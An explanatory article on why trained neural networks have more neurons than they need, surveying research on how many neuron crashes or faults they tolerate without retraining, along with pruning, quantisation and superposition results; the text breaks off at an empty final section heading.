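# Over-provisioning in neural networks and robustness to the loss of neurons

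## What over-provisioning and neuron loss mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small, similar units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Trained networks usually contain more neurons than their task requires, and many networks keep working after some neurons stop. A network is over-provisioned when it has more neurons than the smallest network that reaches the required accuracy. Engineers have asked since at least the early 1990s how many neurons such a network can lose, and the answer depends on much more than the number of extra neurons.

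### Neurons, layers and training

Every neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, which sets how strongly and in which direction that input counts. It adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function, a fixed curve that turns the total into the neuron's output. Two activation functions appear often in work on neuron loss. The sigmoid turns a total x into 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is always between 0 and 1. The rectifier, or ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

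In a feed-forward network, the kind that most of the theory deals with, neurons stand in layers and each layer passes its outputs to the next. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. With one hidden layer of N neurons and a single output, the whole network comes down to a sum:

F_neu(X) = w_1·y_1(X) + w_2·y_2(X) + … + w_N·y_N(X)

Here X is the input, y_i(X) is the output of neuron i on that input, and w_i is the weight on the connection from neuron i to the output. A neuron affects the result only through the product w_i·y_i(X), so losing it changes the result a lot when the weight is large and the neuron is active, but very little when either factor is close to zero.

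Training sets the weights by running the network on examples with known answers, typically thousands of them, measuring the error, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps over the examples until the weights settle. Nobody assigns a job to a particular neuron. Ordinary training also doesn't favour weights that would let the network keep working after losing neurons, because all the neurons are working during training.

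### How a neuron fails

The terms for neuron failure come from distributed computing, the study of systems whose many machines can fail independently. *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) applies them to neural networks by treating each neuron as one such machine. A neuron crashes when it stops sending values, and the neurons after it receive 0 in place of its output. A crash therefore deletes one term from the sum above. A working sigmoid neuron never outputs exactly 0, so its crash always changes the sum unless its outgoing weight is zero. A ReLU neuron already outputs 0 on many inputs, and a crash has no effect on those inputs. Ablation, which removes a component of a trained network to measure the effect, often amounts to a deliberate crash.

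Hardware can also freeze a neuron's output at a fixed value. Gleyo and Girau (2026), in *Population coding to improve fault tolerance of neuromorphic networks in regression*, study spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. They distinguish a "dead" neuron, which has crashed and never fires, from a "saturated" one, which fires at every time step. Saturation is worse because the neuron feeds a constant false signal to everything downstream. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, their ordinary network had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.84 when intact, 4.82 with 10% of its neurons dead, and 9.04 with 10% saturated.

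In a Byzantine failure, the neuron sends arbitrary values. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease compared computer components to generals around an enemy city, some of them traitors who send conflicting messages. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui show that a single Byzantine neuron can ruin any network if the values it sends can be arbitrarily large, so their theory limits the size of those values. Most experiments deal with crashes rather than Byzantine failures.

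All of these are faults inside the network. People also use "robustness" for a network's ability to cope with noisy or misleading inputs. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) calls it a common misunderstanding to confuse this with tolerance of internal faults. Either problem can occur without the other. The paper also distinguishes fault tolerance, which means the system still performs to specification, from graceful degradation, which means only that performance falls gradually as faults accumulate. A network that degrades gracefully can therefore be out of specification after the first fault.

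### Tolerance without retraining

Retraining a damaged network can often restore its performance, as the surviving weights change and other neurons take over the lost work. *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* (2019) calls such methods active because they respond to faults as they appear, and calls methods passive if the redundancy is in place beforehand. It rates passive methods as generally better because active ones cannot cover every possible case.

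El Mhamdi and Guerraoui set retraining aside for a simpler reason. Their examples are flight control, radar and electric cars, and nobody can stop a flight controller in mid-air to retrain it. They therefore ask what a network tolerates with the weights it already has, and they make no assumption about how it got them. From here on, tolerance means the neuron loss a network can withstand without retraining. Recovery by retraining is a different property, and a network can be good at one and poor at the other.

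### The puzzle of the spare neurons

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui themselves raise an obvious objection to this question. If a network can lose ten neurons with no harm to its result, why did the designer include them? A network without waste should tolerate no failures.

Their reply is that designers rarely build a network without waste, since they have no way of knowing how small it could be. The minimal size depends on the function that the network is supposed to approximate, and machine learning is for cases where nobody has that function, only a finite set of examples of it. (There are other reasons for excess size, some of them to do with training itself.)

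The target function F has outputs between 0 and 1, and the allowed error, ε, is the largest error that the user will accept. A network with output F_neu(X) approximates F to within ε if |F(X) − F_neu(X)| ≤ ε for every input X. The minimal size, N_min(ε), is the smallest number of neurons a network needs to do this. Such a number exists because, by a classical theorem, a single hidden layer with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The error that the intact network actually achieves is ε'. If ε' is smaller than ε, the difference ε − ε' is the accuracy margin, the amount of extra error that damage may add before the network's error exceeds ε.

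A network of minimal size tolerates no crash. If a network with N_min(ε) neurons still had an error of at most ε after one of them crashed, deleting that neuron would leave a network of N_min(ε) − 1 neurons with the same output as the crashed network, which contradicts the definition of N_min(ε).

A network needs spare neurons to tolerate losing some, but having them doesn't guarantee that it will. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) describes two extremes, which can be illustrated with a hidden layer of 100 neurons that all compute the same thing, on an input where each outputs 1. In one network, every neuron has an outgoing weight of 1/100, so the output is their average, 1. In the other, one neuron has a weight of 1 and the remaining 99 have a weight of 0, so the output is also 1. The two networks compute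 the same function, and each has 99 more neurons than it needs. In the first, any single crash lowers the output by 0.01. In the second, losing any one of the 99 zero-weight neurons has no effect, but losing the remaining neuron reduces the output to 0.

Most real networks presumably lie between these extremes, and their size doesn't indicate where. Kulakov and colleagues warn that unless faults are controlled for during training, the finished network's tolerance "may be very random", depending on the problem, the architecture and the training examples.

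The surplus neurons are not necessarily idle. Kulakov and colleagues cite an argument by von Seelen and Mallot that a neural network uses all its resources, trading accuracy against computing time, so redundancy differs from reserve capacity. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's measure of over-provision fits this view, because it is based on how far the intact network's error lies below the allowed error rather than on the number of neurons. The extra neurons may all be making the output more precise than required, and losing some of them uses up that extra precision first. However, the margin alone does not determine what a network can lose. Both networks in the example have an ε' of zero, and hence the same margin, but they differ completely in the losses they can tolerate.

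### Three senses of "tolerates"

Researchers mean at least three things when they write that a network tolerates a number of failures.

Worst-case tolerance, the strictest kind, means that a network tolerates k crashes only if its error stays at or below ε for every input, no matter which k neurons fail. The convention comes from distributed computing, where researchers imagine an adversary who picks the most important components to fail and the input on which they matter most.

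El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, thought this too pessimistic for practical use and defined an average version, in which the mean error over all possible sets of k crashed neurons must be at most ε. One can also average over both inputs and crashes, or over inputs alone while assuming the worst set of crashes for each. Their experiments measure the error in all these ways, so a reported "average error" is hard to interpret without knowing what was averaged over.

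The 2019 paper by El-Mhamdi and colleagues uses probabilistic tolerance. It assumes that each neuron crashes independently with some small probability, rather than that a fixed number fail. The network is tolerant if the probability that these crashes add too much error is at most a stated δ.

The 100-neuron example shows how far the verdicts can diverge. Let the allowed error be 0.05.

| Sense of tolerance | Work shared equally | One neuron does everything |
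|---|---|---|
| Worst case: crashes tolerated | 5 | 0 |
| Average: crashes tolerated | 5 | 5 |
| Probabilistic: chance that the error passes 0.05, if each neuron crashes with probability 1% | about 0.05% | 1% |

Judged by mean error alone, the two networks look equally safe. Five random crashes in the second network have a 5% chance of hitting the one neuron that matters, which removes the full output of 1, so the mean error is 0.05, as in the first network. The probabilistic test separates them if the user sets δ between the two figures; a δ of 2% would pass both. The worst-case test separates them most sharply, but it doesn't account for the 99 neurons that the second network could lose without any effect.

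Whether to consider random or worst-case failures depends on what causes them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that random failure is the realistic case for hardware faults. They compare this standard to the one for self-driving cars, which people will consider safe when crashes are rare enough, even if they are still possible. Assuming random failure is reasonable for independent defects scattered over a chip. It is less reasonable if failures cluster or someone chooses which neurons fail, and in those cases only a worst-case guarantee gives real assurance.

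### Who has wanted to know

Hardware builders have the most practical interest in robustness to neuron loss. On an ordinary computer, a neuron is a few numbers in memory, and a fault either stops the whole machine or stops nothing. In neuromorphic chips, each neuron is a physical circuit that can fail on its own. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine a chip of 150 neurons on a satellite, where radiation may destroy up to 50 of them in ten years. There are about 2 × 10^40 ways to lose 50 neurons out of 150, and a full test would have to try each of them on every possible input. Builders therefore want a guarantee of robustness that they can calculate from the weights.

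Early researchers disagreed about how reliable a neural computer's components must be. According to Kulakov and colleagues, Moore argued that the components must be high-quality because there are so many of them. Belfore and Johnson held that the non-critical ones need not be particularly reliable. If the second view is right, manufacturers could sell defective chips. Gleyo and Girau make that case for today's ever smaller circuits, where defect rates are rising, but they add that many networks are not fault tolerant unless they are designed to be. *Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm for Scientific Computing* (2026) tested a spiking algorithm whose design gives several neurons to each point of a mesh. Its accuracy held steady until the share of ablated neurons reached a threshold, which rose with the number of neurons per point.

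A second group removes neurons to find out what they do. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) borrows its method from neuropsychologists, who have learned about the brain's organisation from patients with brain injuries for more than a century. The paper silences parts of language models and profiles the resulting symptoms with a text-only test battery modelled on those for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Tolerance to neuron loss makes these experiments harder to interpret, because if ablating a component changes nothing, the component may have had no role, or the rest of the network may have compensated for its loss.

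Some researchers compare networks with brains, which lose neurons all the time with little visible effect. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) tested the comparison directly by giving a picture-naming task to a damaged model that handles both images and text and checking its errors against those of stroke survivors. Different kinds of damage produced different kinds of error, and some kinds of damage matched the complete error profile of an individual patient. But the model made far fewer formal paraphasias, in which the speaker says a real word that sounds like the right one, than patients for whom these are the main error.

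## Why trained networks are larger than their function needs

Nearly every trained network has more than N_min(ε) neurons, partly because designers don't know the minimum and add extra neurons as a precaution. But they would have reason to exceed the minimum even if they knew it, because networks close to it are hard to train and often predict worse.

### The minimum is unknown

The training examples don't determine N_min(ε), because infinitely many functions fit them and some need far more neurons than others. With an assumption about the target function, one can prove an upper bound on N_min(ε), as Barron (1993) did in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*.

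His theorem applies to functions for which a constant, C_f, is finite. To get C_f, one breaks the function into waves, multiplies the size of each wave by its frequency, and adds up the results. A function that varies slowly has a small C_f, and one that oscillates rapidly has a large one. For every such function and every N, some network with a single hidden layer of N sigmoid neurons achieves

mean squared error ≤ (2·r·C_f)² / N

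Here r is the radius of a ball that contains the inputs, and the mean is over inputs drawn from any fixed probability distribution. In the proof, Barron writes the function as an average over an infinite population of neurons and draws N of them at random. The squared error of the sample's average shrinks as 1/N.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui credit Barron with a stronger statement, N_min(ε) = Θ(1/ε), which means that the minimal size grows in proportion to 1/ε, up to a constant factor. This doesn't follow from the theorem. Barron bounds the squared error, so reducing the typical error (its square root) to ε may take (2·r·C_f/ε)² neurons, and halving ε may take four times as many neurons, not twice as many. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the number of neurons needed. If the target is a single sigmoid neuron, one neuron is enough for any ε. Barron's bound also applies to an average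 over inputs, whereas El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's ε limits the error on every input.

Barron reports that, for the hardest functions in the class, the squared error cannot fall faster than (1/N)^(1+2/d), where d > 1 is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, the required size then grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^1.67, which is also faster than 1/ε. He left the exact rate open. This doesn't affect the 2017 theorem on how many crashes a single-layer network tolerates, because El Mhamdi and Guerraoui state it in terms of ε and ε' and don't use the claim about N_min.

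The ceiling is of limited help to a designer, because working out C_f requires knowing the function. Barron also warns that C_f can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, d. In a later paper, *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, he finds that the number of neurons that gives the best predictions after learning from S examples is roughly C_f·√(S/(d·log S)). The best size therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the function, and calculating it still requires the unknown C_f. As an alternative, Barron proposes choosing the number of neurons from the data, with a penalty for complexity.

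### Small networks are hard to fit

Even if the designer gives up on the true function, it is hard to find the smallest network that gets every training example right. Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* shows this for a network with any number of yes-or-no inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron gives one of two outputs depending on whether its weighted total passes a threshold. Deciding whether any choice of weights fits a given list of examples is NP-complete, like the travelling salesman problem. Nobody has found a method for any NP-complete problem that is sure to stay fast as the problem grows.

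They proved it by disguising a known hard puzzle as a training set. The puzzle gives a set of items and a list of groups of those items, and asks for a division of the items into two parts such that no listed group lies entirely in one part. Blum and Rivest turn every item into a negative example and every group into a positive example located at the sum of its items. Each hidden neuron draws a flat boundary through the space of inputs, and between them the two boundaries must cut off all the negative examples and none of the positive ones. If one boundary cut off every item in a group, it would also cut off their sum, which is a positive example. Any weights that fit the examples therefore yield a valid division of the items, and finding the weights is at least as hard as solving the puzzle. (Six further examples rule out other ways of fitting.)

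Blum and Rivest add that even a close estimate of the smallest sufficient number of hidden neurons is "probably hard" to find. Abrahamsen and colleagues later showed in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that the general training problem is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which most researchers expect to be harder than NP-complete problems. These worst-case results imply that if NP-complete problems have no fast solution, any fast training algorithm will fail on some training sets, though ordinary data may be much easier.

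Blum and Rivest also give a case in which extra size removes the difficulty. They change the output neuron so that it fires when exactly one of the two hidden neurons does, and training is still NP-complete if inputs may take three values. But a single neuron can classify any set of examples that this network can if it receives the products of all pairs of inputs as well as the inputs themselves, and linear programming, a standard technique, finds its weights quickly. With 100 inputs, this neuron has more than 5,000 weights, compared with about 200 in the network.

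### Larger networks train more easily

Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error, and it can get stuck in a bad local minimum, where every small change makes the error worse although a distant setting of the weights would be better. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, studied how network size affects this. They gave random weights to a network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and one output, and recorded its outputs on 2,000 random inputs, so they knew that ten hidden neurons could represent the target exactly. They then trained new networks with 10 to 50 hidden neurons on this data, ten times for each size.

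All of these networks could in principle have reached zero error, but none did. The networks with 40 hidden neurons had the lowest average error on both training examples and new ones, and this was also true with 20,000 examples. Lawrence and colleagues caution against concluding that oversized networks are always better. In their experiment, extra neurons made good results less dependent on lucky starting weights. The larger networks' advantage shrank when they compared the best runs instead of the averages, and they expected it to vanish with enough restarts.

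In a smaller version of the task, with a five-neuron target and trained networks of 5, 15 and 25 hidden neurons, the surplus neurons contributed to the output "in only a minor way". Such a network probably depends on a few neurons and could lose many of the others with little effect. This result fits poorly with von Seelen and Mallot's argument that neural networks use all their resources, although one small task isn't enough to settle the question.

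Safran and Shamir (2017) later studied the same arrangement, in which a "student" network learns from the outputs of a "teacher". In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, they gave a computer-assisted proof that bad local minima exist when both networks have the same number of neurons, anywhere from 6 to 20. In their experiments, training often ended in such minima, and did so more often when the matched networks were larger. When the student was slightly larger than the teacher, this happened far less often.

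*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) offers an explanation, which is that extra neurons can help a network get out of a bad minimum during training. If one neuron in a network stuck at such a minimum is split into two that point in the same direction and add up to the original, the output stays the same. But the two neurons can now move separately, and under a technical condition on the size of the weights, some such movement lowers the error. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved that adding neurons can create a way out of highly symmetric bad minima, and that less symmetric ones need more added neurons.

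Adding neurons does not always remove a bad local minimum. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) constructs a teacher with two inputs and three neurons for which a bad local minimum persists however many neurons the student has. Splitting a particular neuron at that minimum into any number of copies leaves the network stuck. The construction proves that such minima exist, but it does not show how often training ends up in one.

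### Larger networks often predict better

Statisticians long had a good argument against large models. A model with too few parameters (weights and biases) can't fit the pattern in the data, and one with too many also fits the noise, so the error on new data should fall and then rise as the model grows. On this view, excess neurons are harmful and designers should remove them.

In an early counterexample, Lawrence and colleagues trained face-recognition networks on 50 images, five of each of ten people. The smallest network had 6 hidden neurons and 7,810 weights, and the largest had 14 hidden neurons and 18,210 weights, or 364 for every training image. The largest did best on new images, and training all the networks for twice as long changed little. In *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles found that networks with excess capacity generalise well if training stops early.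 One reason they suggest is that the extra capacity helps a network fit sharp bends in the target function.

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) described such results with a single curve, called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as the old theory predicts, and peaks near the size at which the model can just fit every training example. Beyond that size, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) places the threshold where the number of parameters begins to exceed the number of training examples times the number of classes. By this rule, the threshold for the face task was 500 parameters, and even the smallest network was far beyond it. In the artificial task with 2,000 examples and one output, the largest network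 had only 1,101 parameters, so the second descent can't explain why larger networks did better there. They probably did better because they were easier to train.

At the threshold, a model can only just fit its examples, so any noise in them distorts its fit. A much larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, and as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, training may then select a smoother fit. The book also warns that double descent doesn't mean larger models always generalise better. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) attributes the second descent to "flat" solutions, in which small changes to the weights barely affect the error. These take up more of the space of possible weights as the model grows, so training finds them more easily. The paper shows the same curve in a simple linear model, so it isn't unique to neural networks.

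*Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) counts "effective" parameters, a measure of how much freedom a model uses to make predictions. Past the threshold, adding raw parameters reduces the effective number at test time, and error plotted against the effective number follows the old U-shaped curve.

A large, flat network with few effective parameters may not be able to lose many neurons. Flatness concerns small changes to the weights, but a neuron's crash is a large change to a few of them. The effective number of parameters also doesn't measure how many neurons the network could do without.

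### The excess may matter only at the start

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) suggests another reason to build large networks. It reports that one can train a network, prune it, reset the surviving weights to their original random values, and train the smaller network alone to about the same accuracy in about the same number of steps. A small network with a lucky combination of connections and starting weights is called a "winning ticket". On this account, a large network trains well because it contains many small networks, and one of them is likely to be a winning ticket.

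If so, much of the excess is needed only during training, and a designer could remove it afterward. The designer couldn't leave it out from the start, because the procedure finds the winning ticket by first training the large network. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, note that compact networks trained from scratch have so far not matched the accuracy of large networks cut down during or after training.

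### How much pruning can remove

Pruning provides the most direct evidence that trained networks have more weights than they need. In 1990, LeCun, Denker and Solla published Optimal Brain Damage, which estimates how much the error would rise without each weight and removes the weights with the lowest estimates. Many newer methods remove the weights closest to zero.

In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues describe a typical procedure that trains the network fully, removes a fixed percentage of the least important weights, retrains with the original schedule, and repeats the removal and retraining until accuracy suffers. They cite results in which this removed 89% of the weights, or 84% of the filters, from ResNet56, a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The filter figure is more relevant here because a filter is the image-processing counterpart of a neuron,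 while removing 89% of the weights may leave every neuron in place with fewer connections.

Successful pruning shows that a smaller network can perform about as well on the test examples, which gives an upper bound on the minimal size needed for that performance. It does not show that the original network could have lost the same number of neurons to failure, because pruning removes the parts that matter least, whereas a fault may hit any part. The remaining weights are also usually retrained after pruning.

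The two 100-neuron networks described earlier show how large the gap can be between the number of neurons that pruning can remove and the number of crashes a network can tolerate. In the network where one neuron does everything, pruning can remove the other 99 with no effect. In the network where all the neurons share the work equally, pruning can also remove 99, as long as retraining raises the last neuron's weight from 1/100 to 1. Although both networks are 99% prunable, the sharing network tolerated five crashes in the worst case and the other tolerated none. In the early 1990s, Segee and Carter examined the fault tolerance of pruned networks directly.

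### What average accuracy hides

Even as a measure of excess, the pruning figures are probably too high, because they rely on average accuracy. Hooker and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks from scratch at each level of pruning, removing weights gradually during training. They tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall accuracy. They also flagged each image whose most frequent label differed between the pruned and unpruned networks. For comparison, they quantized unpruned networks, storing their weights with fewer bits.

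| Treatment | Accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Pruning 70% of the weights lowered accuracy by less than two points, but it significantly changed relative performance on more than a third of the classes. The average decline among the classes that got worse was much larger than the average gain among those that improved.

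The counts for 30% pruning may be mostly noise from one batch of training runs to another. Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance level, at which chance alone would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes. Rounding to 16 bits hardly changed the accuracy, yet it still produced 58 affected classes and 2,019 flagged images. The counts for 70% and 90% pruning are far too large to be explained by such noise.

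The flagged images were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.81% of a sample of them correctly. Eighty-five people examined flagged and unflagged images and judged that 43.55% of the flagged ones required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. They also found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20.05% of the flagged images, so some of the apparent damage from pruning was on images with no clear right answer. Still, the pattern suggests that the networks used many supposedly spare weights for rare and difficult cases.

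Liebenwein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing the inputs. They define a network's "prune potential" as the largest share of it that one can prune without reducing its performance on a given task. Pruned networks resembled the networks they were pruned from more closely than they resembled separately trained networks, which suggests that pruning preserved much of the original function. But the prune potential fell when the test images contained random noise or corruptions such as changes in weather and brightness, and it varied greatly from one test to another. The researchers advise against any pruning if the inputs may change unexpectedly after deployment, and they question whether networks contain as many redundant parameters as people assume.

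How much of a network is excess therefore depends on the inputs considered. The definition of N_min(ε) requires an error of at most ε on every input, but a test set of clean photographs covers only a small and fairly easy part of those inputs. Excess also depends on the task. With 90% pruning, Hooker and colleagues found significant effects on 637 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, but on two of the ten in CIFAR-10, a set of small images. They suspect that their network still had enough weights for the smaller task after pruning.

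### Does longer training use up the excess?

Evidence from language models suggests that the excess depends on how long the network trains, as well as on its size and task. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) trained 465 language models at various numerical precisions and measured the effect of rounding the weights after training. The main set of models had 30 million to 220 million parameters and trained on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

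The more data a model had trained on, the more damage the rounding did. For the same amount of data, larger models suffered less. A formula of this kind fitted the results closely:

added error = c · (D^a / M^b) · e^(−P/g)

M is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, P the number of bits kept per weight, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the data. Since a and b are similar, the damage depends roughly on D/M, the number of tokens per parameter. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor. Beyond a certain point, further training makes the rounded model worse, even though it still improves the original.

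Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so that any disturbance destroys more of it. If they are right, two networks of the same size can have very different amounts of spare capacity. This would matter to companies, which often train small models for a long time to make them cheaper to run. By a common rule of thumb, training makes the best use of computing power at about 20 tokens per parameter. Llama-3-8B, which Meta released in 2024, received about 2,000. Kumar and colleagues tested much smaller models, with at most about 1,000 tokens per parameter, so applying their formula to Llama-3-8B is an extrapolation.

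Kumar and colleagues also studied models that use low precision during training, and found that fewer bits per weight had the same effect as fewer parameters. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses this idea of a smaller "effective" model in its own formula. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) derives a somewhat different result for a simple mathematical model, in which one type of rounding acts like having less training data and also adds an extra error. Both papers study low precision during training, so the evidence that long training uses up spare capacity still comes mainly from the rounding experiments of Kumar and colleagues.

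How far that evidence applies to neuron loss is uncertain, because rounding changes every weight slightly while a crash removes one neuron completely. Hooker and colleagues conclude that networks withstand rounding much better than the removal of weights, but they compare 8-bit rounding with 90% pruning, which reduced accuracy far more. At the same accuracy, 76.46%, rounding affected 119 classes and 30% pruning affected 68. That comparison is also unfair, because the pruned networks could adapt during training and the rounded ones couldn't. A direct test would save copies of one network at successive stages of training, crash random neurons in each copy without retraining it, and compare how much the error rises.

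## How the remaining neurons absorb a loss

A network may lose a neuron without much harm because that neuron contributed little, or because later steps in the calculation hide the damage. Neither requires the remaining neurons to do anything new. In some networks, the remaining neurons also change their outputs without any retraining, which makes up for part of the loss.

### Three networks with the same output

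The two 100-neuron networks described earlier both output 1. Network A is the one whose neurons contribute equally, and network B is the one that relies on a single neuron. In a third network, C, 50 neurons contribute +5.02 each and 50 contribute −5.00 each, so its output is 251 − 250, which is also 1.

As before, a crash changes A's output by 0.01 and either leaves B's output unchanged or eliminates it. In C, it moves the output by about five times the correct value, down to −4.02 if the lost neuron was positive and up to 6 if it was negative.

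| Effect of one crash | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Average size of the change, ignoring its sign | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.01 |
| Largest change, ignoring its sign | 0.01 | 1 | 5.02 |

The average change must be the same in all three networks. Crashing neuron i changes the output by −w_i·y_i(X), so the average over all N neurons is −F_neu(X)/N, which depends only on the output and the number of neurons. Every 100-neuron network of this form that outputs 1 has an average change of −0.01, however well or badly it tolerates a crash. Averaging the changes without their signs distinguishes C from the other two, because its large rises and falls no longer cancel. A and B still look similar by this measure, but they differ in their largest change.

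El-Mhamdi and colleagues present A as the best arrangement for random crashes and B as the worst, because adding neurons reduces the variance of the error in A but not in B. However, B is the worst only if no neuron's contribution can cancel another's. Without that restriction, C is far worse.

In C, a second crash can also reduce the error. If a positive neuron crashes and then a negative one does, the output goes from 1 to −4.02 and back up to 0.98. Two neurons that crash at random are about as likely as not to have opposite signs.

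### Small contributions and copies

Network A tolerates the loss of neurons because each one contributes little to the output. When k neurons crash, the output changes by at most the sum of their absolute contributions, which in A is 0.01·k. This limit applies only to inputs that keep the contributions small. A network could behave like A on ordinary inputs but like B on a rare input that strongly activates a single neuron.

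Replication makes individual contributions smaller without changing the network's function. It replaces a neuron with m copies, each with the same incoming weights and 1/m of the outgoing weight. Together the copies contribute as much as the original did, so the crash of one copy changes the output by only 1/m as much as the original's crash would have. Replacing B's one working neuron with 100 copies produces A plus B's 99 idle neurons.

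Protecting C would take many more neurons. With ten copies of every neuron, it would have 1,000 neurons, and a crash would still change the output by about 0.5. Reducing every contribution to 0.01 would take 502 copies of each positive neuron and 500 of each negative one, or 50,100 neurons in all. Piuri (2001), in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, discusses an earlier proposal to spread a finished network over more neurons so that each contributes less. He objects that it needs too many neurons to be feasible in any hardware.

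### Flat activation functions and decision margins

Activation functions in later layers can reduce or eliminate the effect of a crash. Suppose a crash reduces the total input to a sigmoid neuron in the next layer by 2. If the total was 8, it becomes 6, and the neuron's output falls from 0.9997 to 0.9975. If the total was 1, it becomes −1, and the output falls from 0.73 to 0.27. The output falls over 200 times as far in the second case because the sigmoid is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. A ReLU neuron's output doesn't change if its total is negative both before and after the crash, but it falls by the full loss if both totals are positive.

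Piuri turns this into a condition for masking. The designer chooses the largest acceptable error in the neuron's output, then finds the point on the curve beyond which the output is within that error of its limit. The neuron masks a fault if the total is beyond that point, on the same side of the curve, both with and without the fault. A step function outputs one of two values depending on whether the total passes a threshold, so it masks a fault perfectly as long as the total stays on the same side of the threshold. If the total crosses the threshold, the output flips and the error is as large as it can be.

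Some researchers have modified training to push neurons into the flat regions. Piuri argues that such techniques assume small errors, and that errors are often large, especially in digital hardware. He also points out that nothing masks a fault in an output neuron, because no neuron follows it. The same is true of crashes in A, B and C, whose output is a plain sum.

A classifier has one more layer of protection. It computes a score for each category and reports the category with the highest score, so damage can shift the scores without changing the answer. The lead of the winning category over the runner-up is the decision margin. (It differs from the accuracy margin, ε − ε', in that it varies from input to input.)

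Suppose A, B and C each answer "yes" when their output is above 0.5. A can now lose any 49 neurons, compared with only 5 when the allowed error was 0.05. B still fails if its one working neuron crashes. C answers correctly after half of the possible single-neuron crashes, since an output of 6 also counts as "yes". Counting correct answers can therefore hide very large changes in the output. Small decision margins may also be why pruning mostly changed the labels of difficult images in Hooker and colleagues' experiments.

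### Features that share neurons

Neurons in a large network usually take part in many calculations at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) examine how a layer can represent more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Some features have their own neuron, while others correspond to a pattern of activity across many neurons, which can be pictured as a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron.

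A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use these extra directions to represent features, but the features then interfere, so when one is active, others appear slightly active too. If most features are absent most of the time, they rarely interfere, and a ReLU can filter out small false signals. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement superposition.

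"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrates superposition in small networks trained to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

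Suppose that a layer of 100 neurons stores each feature as a pattern in which every neuron has the value +0.1 or −0.1. The next layer reads the feature by multiplying each neuron's output by its value in the pattern and adding the results, which gives 100 × 0.01 = 1. This is the same case as network A. If one neuron crashes, every feature in the layer loses 1% of its strength.

The crash also makes the features slightly harder to tell apart. Two patterns are at right angles if they agree on 50 neurons and disagree on 50, because the fifty products of +0.01 then cancel the fifty of −0.01. Removing a neuron leaves an overlap of 0.01. The terms cancel as they do in C, but each is so small that losing one does little harm. A layer with one neuron per feature would instead lose one feature completely and keep the others intact.

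The harm is slight only if the layer spreads each feature over many neurons. In the pentagon, losing one of the two dimensions would do severe harm. If one feature lay along the surviving dimension, it would keep its full strength, but two others would keep about 65% and the last two about 10%.

A layer in superposition spreads its features across many neurons, but it may still have little spare capacity, because interference between those features already causes some of the error the task allows. Whether a small loss to every feature matters depends on how much more error the task allows.

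### Spiking networks that rebalance themselves

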